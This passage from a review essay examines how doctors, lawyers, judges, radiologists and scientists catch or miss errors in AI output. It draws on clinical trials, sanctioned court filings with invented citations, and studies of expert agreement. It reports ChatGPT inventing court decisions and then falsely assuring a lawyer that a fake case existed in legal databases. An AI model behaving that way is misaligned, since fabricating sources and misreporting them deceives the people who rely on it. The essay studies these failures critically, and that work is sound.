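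Doctors who had been right were much less likely to keep their answer when CORA's sources seemed to support its wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they found no support for CORA's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported it. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether the sources supported CORA. A doctor already half persuaded by CORA's answer may have read the sources more generously, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

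Someone who accepted every answer from CORA without reading the sources would have been right 87.5% of the time, more often than the doctors were with its help. In the 219 decisions where only one of the two was right at first, CORA was right in 171 and the doctor in 48. Doctors who changed their minds were therefore often making a reasonable choice. They rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, failing to adopt CORA's correct answer in 61 of the 171 decisions and giving up a correct answer for a wrong one in 17 of the 48.

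Giving up a correct diagnosis on the AI's advice may be a more serious mistake than sticking to a wrong one, because it harms a patient the doctor would otherwise have treated properly. A doctor who sticks to her own wrong diagnosis would have made that mistake without the AI.

The setting may have made the doctors more resistant to wrong advice than they would be at work. They committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, and rating the sources made them look at the evidence. The MedStar doctors, by contrast, started from the AI's draft.

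Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, seem to have resisted wrong advice better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which they examined lung samples with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120 readings (10%), a pathologist became less accurate by adopting the model's mistake. The equivalent figure for CORA is 17 of 92 (18%).

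The lung model was wrong only 2.3% of the time, so the pathologists should have been easy to mislead if reliable tools make people less watchful, as the MedStar researchers suggest. They may have done better because the model gave them a prediction about an image without a fluent argument, and they could examine the image themselves. But they didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because that number includes any samples that a pathologist would have misread without the AI.

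## Invented citations in courts, papers and official reports

The researchers in those trials could count missed errors because they already knew which advice was wrong. At work nobody knows this in advance, so a missed error usually comes to light only if someone else finds it later. Courts leave a good record of these discoveries because lawyers file their arguments publicly, their opponents have a reason to look for weaknesses, and judges explain in writing what went wrong. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, listed 1,455 decisions about AI-invented material by 17 May 2026, and the total has since passed 2,000. The usual problem is a citation to a court decision that doesn't exist.

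### How a model invents a court case

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions, and each citation shows where to find one. In early 2023, ChatGPT made up the citation "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". If it were real, it would refer to a dispute between someone called Varghese and the airline, decided in 2019 by a federal appeals court called the Eleventh Circuit, with the decision beginning on page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series.

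A model that has no real case to cite fills in likely details, and these can be consistent with each other. In *Mata v. Avianca*, where a lawyer cited the invented Varghese case, Judge Castel looked up what was really printed at the places ChatGPT had cited. He gives the real decision and its year for eight of the invented citations. ChatGPT's year was right for the volume in all eight, and its court matched the real one in four. Checking the years against the volume numbers would not have exposed any of these eight citations.

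In two of the invented citations, ChatGPT seems to have kept a real case's name and volume number and guessed the rest. The Supreme Court did decide a case called Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, which is in volume 516 of the court's reports, but ChatGPT put its Zicherman in volume 516 of the *Federal Reporter*. The real In re BDC 56 is in volume 330 of the *Federal Reporter*, but ChatGPT put its version in volume 330 of a series for bankruptcy cases.

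ChatGPT also wrote excerpts from some of these decisions, with docket numbers and the names of real judges. One of the three judges it assigned to Varghese sat on a different appeals court. The Varghese text begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Varghese, then discusses Anish Varghese, who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision cites itself as a precedent. A careful reader could have become suspicious without opening a legal database.

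Asking a model for a case that supports an argument can also encourage it to invent one, because the request assumes that such a case exists. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested how models behave when none of the answers they are offered is right. Ten models read excerpts from US court opinions in which the description of a cited case was blank, and chose the missing description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right description with one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". The six models that write text, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, still picked a description in 38% to 86% of those items.

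Four other models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked an option in 30% to 61% of the items that had no right answer. The most cautious of them also answered "none of these" in 26% of the items that had a right answer, compared with fewer than 8% for the text-writing models. In signal detection terms, part of its advantage therefore came from a stricter threshold for picking an option.

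Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often ChatGPT invents case citations when it writes freely. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions and checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. Early versions, based on GPT-3.5, invented around 25% of their citations. Versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024 invented as few as 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%.

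Even at the lowest of these rates, 1.23% per citation, a brief with 27 citations would have about a 28% chance of containing at least one invented case if the errors were independent. At 6.57%, the chance would be 84%. Invented citations probably cluster, since a question with no good answer is likely to produce several at once, so the real share of affected briefs should be lower.

The newer versions also cited less famous cases. Later courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the typical case from one of the GPT-4o versions. A judge may know the landmark cases well enough to spot a false one, but would not be surprised to see an obscure case for the first time.

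Companies that sell legal research tools try to solve the problem by having the tool search a database of real cases and write its answer from the results. This helps, but errors remain. Varun Magesh and colleagues found that leading products of this kind hallucinated in 17% to 33% of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That rate is per query, whereas Liu and colleagues counted citations, so the two can't be compared directly.

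Courts have seen such errors too. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the Sixth Circuit as saying the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Charlotin attributes seven invented cases in a New York lawsuit that month to a LexisNexis product.

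### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty governing such claims. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family and thought it was a powerful search engine.

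Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. He then asked it for cases that supported the point, and then for more. ChatGPT supplied summaries and excerpts, which he quoted in his brief without having seen a full decision.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March 2023, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar. He did not open any of the cases or ask how Schwartz had found them, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

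Avianca's lawyers noticed within two weeks. On 15 March they told the court that they could not find most of the cases, listed seven by name, and added that the few they could find did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but assumed that ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere he couldn't reach, and later testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

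Castel searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and ordered LoDuca in April to produce copies. Schwartz understood from the order that the court could not find them either. The two lawyers gained an extra week by falsely telling the court that LoDuca was on holiday, and on 25 April they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, again under LoDuca's signature. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit then confirmed that Varghese was not a real decision of that court.

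Schwartz had also searched for the Varghese case himself and found nothing. His testimony doesn't make clear whether he searched before the first filing or only before the second, but either way he presented the case to the court afterwards. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, and it answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases.

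The lawyers admitted on 25 May that ChatGPT had produced the cases. On 22 June Castel found that both had acted in bad faith. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that he ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision, according to the summary of the order in the Southern District of New York's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023). Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

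### Authors and the colleagues who sign

Two years later, two large teams of lawyers made much the same mistake in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California. The court had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as a special master to settle disputes over which documents the insurer could keep private. A lawyer at one of the firms representing Jacqueline Lacey drafted an outline with AI tools, which he named as CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, the ABA Journal reported. He sent the outline to the other firm without mentioning the tools, and the lawyers there put it into the brief without asking where it came from. Wilner found that nobody at either firm had checked the citations.

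About nine of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist, according to Wilner's order for the Central District of California (2025). On 14 April 2025, the day he received the brief, Wilner told the lawyers that he could not confirm two of the authorities. A few hours later they thanked him for catching the errors and sent back the brief without those two, but it still contained about half a dozen other errors.

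The lawyers at the second firm knew by then that some of the research was false, and they could have looked up the rest. Wilner thought refiling the brief was perhaps their worst failure. He refused to consider the briefs, denied the request for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

The lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. When the judge asked him to explain, he filed a response containing another false citation, then another brief with one more. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 towards another lawyer's costs.

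In both *Flycatcher* and *Mata*, the lawyer treated a model's approval as if it came from a database. Reviewing a text with AI has some use, but it is a different kind of check from running a program that looks up each citation in a real database.

A lawyer who signs a brief may have little time to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had breached their professional duties and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The judge spared the third, a local lawyer who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

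### Opponents and judges

Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to check citations, though they also miss errors. Avianca's lawyers caught the false cases in *Mata*. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a Los Angeles lawyer had to pay $7,500 in December 2025 after the other side objected to fabricated quotations and misstated cases in his brief. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided by the Seventh Circuit in March 2026, a lawyer had cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation. The government's lawyers did not point this out, and the judges wrote that this silence gave them "pause, albeit to a lesser degree" than the original mistake.

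Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) suggests why nobody on the other side noticed the false cases. They were cited for the "standard of review", the rule for how closely an appeals court examines an earlier decision, and both sides agreed on what that rule was. A lawyer has little reason to look up a case cited for a statement she accepts, so an invented case can easily go unnoticed when the claim attached to it is true. Wilner similarly remarked that the invented material in *Lacey* was not far off the real law.

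If the opponent misses a false citation, the judge and clerks are the last people who can catch it before it affects a ruling. Wilner found the brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked up the decisions it cited to learn more about them. He wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia appeals court decision, describes a woman who asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not made a proper effort to notify her of it. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two invented cases. The husband's lawyer had cited both in her own filing, and she appears to have drafted the order. Judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign. This removes a check, because the judge starts from a finished text, as the doctors with AI-drafted replies did.

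The wife's appeal pointed out that the two cases did not exist. The husband's lawyer did not address this in her brief, and 11 of the brief's 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. She cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay her fees. The appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose. The judges said they could only speculate that AI had written the brief, and made no finding about how the false cases got into the trial court's order.

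Eleven days later, a judge in another Georgia court issued *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Schwall, 2025), which introduced a certification for citations in draft orders as well as briefs. Such a rule helps only if it makes people check the citations. LoDuca had already declared under penalty of perjury that his document was true.

In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court cancelled a trial court's order in a criminal case, *Payne v. State*. Charlotin lists two invented cases and two misrepresented ones in that matter, and says both a prosecutor and a judge relied on false material. By April 2026 his database contained 16 entries involving judges, according to a revised version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025).

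### Arbitration awards, papers and reports

Higher courts do not routinely review some official documents, such as arbitrators' awards. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Charlotin lists four invented cases and one invented scholarly work in the award. The award reached a court because one side stood to gain from challenging it.

A reference in a scientific paper has a similar form to a legal citation, with authors, a title, a journal, a volume and a year, and a model can invent one in the same way. Peer reviewers, the scientists who assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, are mostly volunteers who judge whether the research is sound. Unlike Avianca's lawyers, they gain nothing by proving that a reference in the introduction is false.

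A consultant's report to a government department may have even fewer readers with a reason to check its references, since the client wants to use it and nobody has to file a reply. If motive matters as much as the court cases suggest, false references should go unnoticed for longer in papers and reports than in contested lawsuits. The court figures can't be used to estimate how common false references are in papers and reports.

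### Counting the cases

Charlotin's database has grown quickly. It held 129 cases from 12 countries around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 712 in late December, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database showed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, 2,184 after an update on 10 October. Demir gives a slightly later figure of 2,203.

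Of Demir's 2,203 cases, 1,264 (57%) date from 2026. The other 939 are from earlier years, over 200 more than the database contained in late December 2025. Charlotin has evidently kept finding older decisions, so the 2026 figure will probably keep rising after the year ends.

Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found that 68% of the entries came from the United States. The rest came from dozens of other countries, including Canada, Australia, India, Israel and Britain.

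| US entries | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| All, including judges, experts and prosecutors | 1,492 |
| Lawyers, decisions from 2023 | 4 |
| Lawyers, decisions from 2024 | 14 |
| Lawyers, decisions from 2025 | 207 |
| Lawyers, decisions from 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

People without a lawyer account for 59% of the US entries. They usually have no subscription to a commercial legal database, and Liu and colleagues note that many don't know that AI can invent cases. Courts often give them only a warning.

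Besides decisions that punished lawyers, the database includes some in which a court only issued a warning or asked for an explanation, and some in which a party alleged AI use that nobody confirmed. For 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, it lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so some of the errors may have reached the filings without the lawyer using AI. The lawyer in *Dec*, for example, reported copying the false cases from someone else's brief.

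### Why the count is not a detection rate

Researchers can't calculate a detection rate from the database because it doesn't include the number of filings with invented citations that nobody noticed. The 1,264 decisions from 2026 would be half of all filings with invented citations if there were about 2,500 in total, and 1% if there were about 126,000.

Charlotin says he tracks only false citations that a court has discussed, so his records leave out many of the errors that people catch. A lawyer who finds a false case in her own draft deletes it, and no court hears of it. An opponent may point out an error privately, and the other side may withdraw the document before a judge comments. A judge may also ignore a citation she can't find and decide the case on other grounds.

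A judge who suspects AI use may still not check a brief for errors. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka* (January 2026), a Kansas court warned a man representing himself about AI but did not determine whether his brief contained false material. Charlotin ran the brief through a checking program he had built, which found at least two invented cases and several misrepresentations.

For the same reason, the growth in the count is hard to interpret. More people may be using AI, judges and opponents may be checking more carefully now that they know about the problem, and Charlotin may be hearing about more of the decisions. Comparisons between lawyers and people representing themselves are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made, and judges may look harder at documents from people with no legal training.

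The database probably contains too few of the subtler errors. In 933 of the 2,203 cases in Demir's count (42%), someone had cited a real decision for something it did not support. The share among all filings with errors, caught or not, is likely to be higher, because a court can tell that a case is invented when it can't find it, but has to read a real decision to see that a filing misstates it.

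### Rulings on what lawyers did afterwards

Penalties have become heavier in the worst cases. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (2025) reports that a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for briefs "replete" with invented citations and quotations, in the state's first published ruling on the subject. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* describes a Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations. The largest amount Vaquill found against a US lawyer was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, but the median of the 158 US cases with a dollar figure was $3,000. These amounts include the other side's legal costs as well as fines.

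Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a smaller one. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and said much the same. The judge in *Couvrette* called it a cover-up when the invented cases were deleted but the claims they supported were left in.

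These rulings mostly concern what happened after the error came out, so a large penalty is poor evidence that the original mistake was hard to see. Large penalties may also discourage lawyers from reporting their own errors if they doubt that courts will reward them for doing so.

### Whether people looked

The court decisions give enough detail in some cases to separate people who looked for an error from people who didn't.

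| Case | Author | Colleagues | Opponent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Searched for one case, didn't find it and used it anyway | Read for flow and grammar | Caught it | Searched and confirmed |
| *Lacey* | Didn't check | Didn't check, then removed only the two errors they were told about | Unknown | Looked up decisions and queried two |
| *Shahid* | Unknown | Unknown | Raised it on appeal | Trial judge issued an order with two invented cases |
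| *Dec* | Didn't check | Unknown | Didn't catch it | Appeals court caught it |
| *Flycatcher* | Relied on AI review | Unknown | Unknown | Found 14 invented cases |

Most of the authors and colleagues had not checked the citations. The only author in the table who searched a legal database for an invented case didn't find it, but he explained away its absence. A Colorado lawyer, whom the state suspended in November 2023, had also found the problem before his hearing, according to Vaquill. He didn't tell the court and blamed an intern. Both men had noticed that something was wrong, so neither error was too well hidden to find.

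An invented case is much easier to check than the answers in the experiments with programmers and doctors. Kabir's programmers were looking for errors and still accepted 39% of the wrong answers, whereas searching a database for a case's reference takes a few minutes at most and gives a nearly yes-or-no answer. Schwartz knew of free websites he could have used. Fluency seems to matter here mainly because it makes people skip the search.

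The evidence overrepresents careless people, though, because anyone who checked every citation and caught the false ones never got into the record. Judges also rely on what lawyers admit, and "I didn't check" may be less embarrassing than "I checked and missed it". Finding out how often lawyers check would take a random sample of ordinary briefs, with every citation in them verified.

Wilner is the clearest example of someone who looked and still missed something. He at first questioned only two authorities, although about nine citations were wrong. Two out of nine is not a fair measure of his ability to catch errors, because he was reading to understand the argument, not to audit the brief. One of the problems he found was a long quotation attributed to *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, a real decision. A search would have shown that the case existed, and he discovered that the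 quotation was false only by reading the decision.

Misstated holdings are even harder to catch. Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania lawyer who cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point about what someone suing for defamation must prove. The case exists, and the volume, page and year are correct, but the decision doesn't address that point. To catch this, a reader has to read the decision and understand it well enough to know that the point is missing. Even then, lawyers are more likely to disagree about whether a case supports a claim than about whether it exists.

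Liu and colleagues had AI do the checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeals briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 case descriptions written by language models. Their best system, GPT-5 with access to legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors overall. It reliably caught invented cases and mismatched names, but found 83.2% of misstated content and only 52.8% of wrong page references.

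It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 55.0%. Given its detection rate, that score implies that only about four in ten of its flags were correct, so a lawyer using it would still have had to look up many good citations. Some of its failures came from missing information, such as page numbers that only paying subscribers can see, an obstacle that people without a lawyer also face.

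The researchers also ran the system on briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models were in use. It found several citation errors, which suggests that lawyers and courts were already missing some.

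## How the evaluator's expertise changes detection

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, had decades of legal experience but knew almost nothing about ChatGPT. Whether he counts as an expert depends on whether expertise means knowing the subject or knowing the tool.

An evaluator can be an expert in four ways. She may have many years of experience in the field, and researchers often compare people this way because seniority is easy to record. She may know about the particular kind of error, as a programmer would after reading that MD5 is unsafe for passwords. She may be familiar with AI output. Or she may be able to do the task unaided, so she can compare her own answer with the AI's. These often go together, but a surgeon with 30 years' experience may never have used a chatbot.

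### Radiologists proofreading reports

The simplest way to test the effect of seniority is to give people of different rank the same errors to find. In *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024) collected 200 reports on X-rays and CT and MRI scans from one hospital and planted 150 errors in 100 of them. The errors included omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Six radiologists then looked for them: two residents (still in training), two attending physicians (who had finished training) and two senior radiologists.

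| | Errors caught, average of two readers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 120 of 150 (80.0%) | 72.9% to 85.6% |
| Attending physicians | 120 of 150 (80.0%) | 72.9% to 85.6% |
| Senior radiologists | 134 of 150 (89.3%) | 83.4% to 93.3% |

The seniors caught an average of 14 more errors than the residents, but most of that lead came from one senior, who caught 142. The other senior must have caught 126, only six more than the average resident. The 16-error gap between the two seniors was larger than the average gap between seniors and residents. With two readers at each level, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of rank from the effect of having one very good proofreader in the group.

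The attending physicians had finished their training but caught errors no better than the residents. That makes sense for errors such as a misspelt word or a left knee that becomes a right knee halfway through, which a careful resident can notice. The gap might have been larger for errors that only a specialist would recognise. The detection rates also don't account for false alarms, so a senior's higher rate could come partly from being quicker to flag something as an error.

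The errors imitated slips that people and speech recognition software make, and they may differ from a language model's mistakes. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, reported much worse results for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, which was given no worked examples. A detection score probably depends as much on which errors the researchers chose as on who is looking for them.

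### Radiologists shown a wrong score

Seniority made a clearer difference when radiologists had to resist a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard set of numbered categories that runs from a normal image to one that strongly suggests cancer. Beside each mammogram they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI system, although the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

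*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test in which nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI system's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in a blood vessel.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
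| Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Falsely marked brain scans rated unremarkable, without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| The same brain scans rated unremarkable, with AI | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

All three groups of readers did about equally well on the mammograms when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got over half of those mammograms wrong. Suggestions that exaggerated the danger also pulled inexperienced readers further from the true category (an average bias of 4.0, against 1.2 for the very experienced).

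The mammogram readers always saw an AI suggestion, so nobody knows how they would have rated the 12 mammograms alone. The brain scan experiment also tested readers without the AI. In that condition, inexperienced and very experienced readers each rated the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the AI's marks, the inexperienced readers did so in only 7 of 30, while the very experienced readers' figure didn't change. The inexperienced readers could apparently read these scans about as well as the very experienced ones, but they often gave up their own reading when the AI's marks contradicted it. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced readers in the mammogram experiment were also less confident in their own ratings. Experience may therefore help partly by giving readers a reason to trust their own judgment.

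The brain scan groups had only about three readers each, and other research is less reassuring about experts. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

The mammogram and brain scan readers didn't have to judge fluent text. A BI-RADS suggestion is a single category with no argument attached, so a radiologist can't look for contradictions or invented details in it, as a reader of ChatGPT's *Varghese* decision could. She can only look at the image and decide whether to trust the suggestion or her own reading. The results show how readily people with different levels of experience defer to a machine, but they can't simply be applied to a well-written paragraph, which gives a reader more reasons to be persuaded and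 more to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an experiment in which residents assessed breast imaging with risk estimates from a language model. Wrong estimates did not significantly lower the residents' accuracy in choosing the BI-RADS category, but they did make decisions about what to do next significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had identified the right category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

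These residents could often read the image correctly but still acted on advice that contradicted their reading. Perhaps they were less sure what to do about a finding than how to identify it. More senior doctors might have rejected the advice.

### Questions beyond the reader's ability

Most people who use a chatbot ask it to do some things they can't do themselves. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) used two surveys, mostly of non-experts, to test whether people become more suspicious as questions get harder, since they should expect more mistakes.

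The researchers used five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a certain distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as extracting the list of drugs from a patient's history. In one survey, participants judged how hard the questions were, and the researchers used these judgments to rate each question from 0 to 100 by the share of people expected to fail it. In the other survey, participants read answers from language models and marked each one as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure.

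The models made more errors on harder questions, and participants could tell which questions were hard. But they did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, and they often accepted wrong ones even though they could always choose "unsure". Zhou and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, because participants had the information to be more careful but didn't use it enough.

The researchers also looked for a safe zone, a range of questions easy enough that the model rarely errs or people reliably catch it when it does. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are an exception because checking one takes very different skills from solving one. Participants expected about 97% of people to fail to unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone given the answer "acknowledgements" can compare the letters and be certain within a minute. Checking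 an answer to a question about the largest city less than 98 km from Altea, in Spain, requires a map and population figures, and a wrong answer that names a real city nearby looks as plausible as the right one.

People can therefore sometimes catch errors in a task they couldn't do unaided. Being able to do the task matters most when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again. Paid programmers who couldn't run the code had the same difficulty in OpenAI's experiment with pairs of programs.

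Zhou and colleagues tested models released between 2020 and 2023, none of which used outside tools or the longer reasoning that is now common. Newer models get many of these questions right, so errors now begin at a higher level of difficulty. If people still don't become more suspicious as questions get harder, most of the remaining errors will be in the questions they are least able to check.

### Forty-five scientists as the standard

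Scientists who judge work in their own specialty should be much better placed to catch errors than Zhou's participants. Researchers rely on this when they use expert opinion as the ground truth for a detection rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail how such experts work.

Researchers collected the reviews that human experts had written before publication for 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They also had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. They then split all the reviews into 2,960 criticisms and asked 45 scientists from 25 institutions to judge whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the evidence supported it. The scientists included 23 faculty members and nine doctoral students, and each chose papers they felt qualified to assess.

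The scientists rated 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer as correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude and 81.9% for Gemini. The comparison favours the best human reviewers, because the same scientists chose them. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, so their opinion of AI may have affected the ratings.

The scientists' comments show that they caught errors that take real knowledge or patient reading to notice. Claude wrote that a paper on air pollution ignored a known bias in climate models. A scientist answered that the paper dealt with the bias in lines 489 to 496 and gave the equation. In 37 comments, scientists objected that the AI had called something missing when the paper contained it. A particle physicist noted that GPT-5.2 had criticized a paper for not publishing data that teams at CERN normally keep internal. That criticism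 was accurate, but someone outside the field could not have known how little it mattered.

In other comments, scientists relied on their experience of what colleagues accept and did not test the AI reviewer's claim. One wrote "I did not personally check the repository and the code" about a claim that a paper's materials were incomplete. Another wrote "I did not do the statistical analysis the AI is claiming" about a statistical objection, and added that the paper's method was generally accepted in the field. A third said the AI might be right about the statistics of an MRI safety study, since "I am not a statistics expert", but considered the issue marginal. Kim and colleagues list all three comments among the weaknesses of the AI reviewers, under ignorance of the field's norms or excessive harshness.

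When Gemini claimed that a paper's code leaked the test answers into the model's input, a scientist read the code, confirmed the leak and found another bug that Gemini had missed. In a paper about a wireless health patch, Gemini pointed out that the code took about two readings a second, not the 800 reported. Experience in the field does little to catch such an error if nobody opens the file, and the scientist who assessed this one said that a human reviewer wouldn't open the raw code to find it. The scientist added that if the code was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

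To see how far the labels could be trusted, the researchers gave 27 of the papers to a second scientist. The two agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of 908 cases. That sounds high, but both scientists marked most criticisms as correct, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

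The researchers report a κ of 0.28, which implies that the two scientists would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. If they were equally strict, each marked about one criticism in nine as incorrect, so someone who marked every criticism as correct would have agreed with either of them about 89% of the time. When one scientist marked a criticism as incorrect, the other did so only about a third of the time. By the same calculation, this share was about half for AI criticisms and a fifth for human ones.

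Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, Gwet's AC1, which works better when one answer is much more common than the other. They report an AC1 of 0.82, which they call almost perfect. AC1 is a fair summary of how often the scientists agreed overall, but a detection rate depends on the small group of outputs that someone labelled wrong, and agreement on those was poor. Some of the disagreement may not come from mistakes, because the instructions told the scientists to mark a criticism incorrect if they had any slight doubt about it or found it unclear, and two careful people can apply that rule differently.

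Errors in the ground-truth labels can make a good evaluator's detection rate look low. Suppose 20 of 200 outputs are wrong, and the expert who labels them catches 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. She labels 21 outputs as wrong, but nine of those are correct. An evaluator who makes no mistakes rejects the 20 outputs that are actually wrong. Only 12 of them are among the expert's 21, so his measured detection rate is 57%.

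If two such experts made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 87% of the outputs, with a κ of 0.29, close to what Kim and colleagues observed. Other combinations of error rates would produce similar agreement, so this calculation doesn't estimate how many errors in the outputs the 45 scientists missed. But an expert standard can miss a large share of the errors even when the experts agree on 86% of the outputs.

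Experts reviewing the same paper also notice different things. Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review. Some of the rest were matters of taste, but a single expert evidently misses some of a paper's problems. Kim and colleagues turned their data into a test for AI reviewers, in which a human criticism counts as one the AI should have found only if both scientists rated it correct, significant and well supported.

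### Which kind of expertise helped

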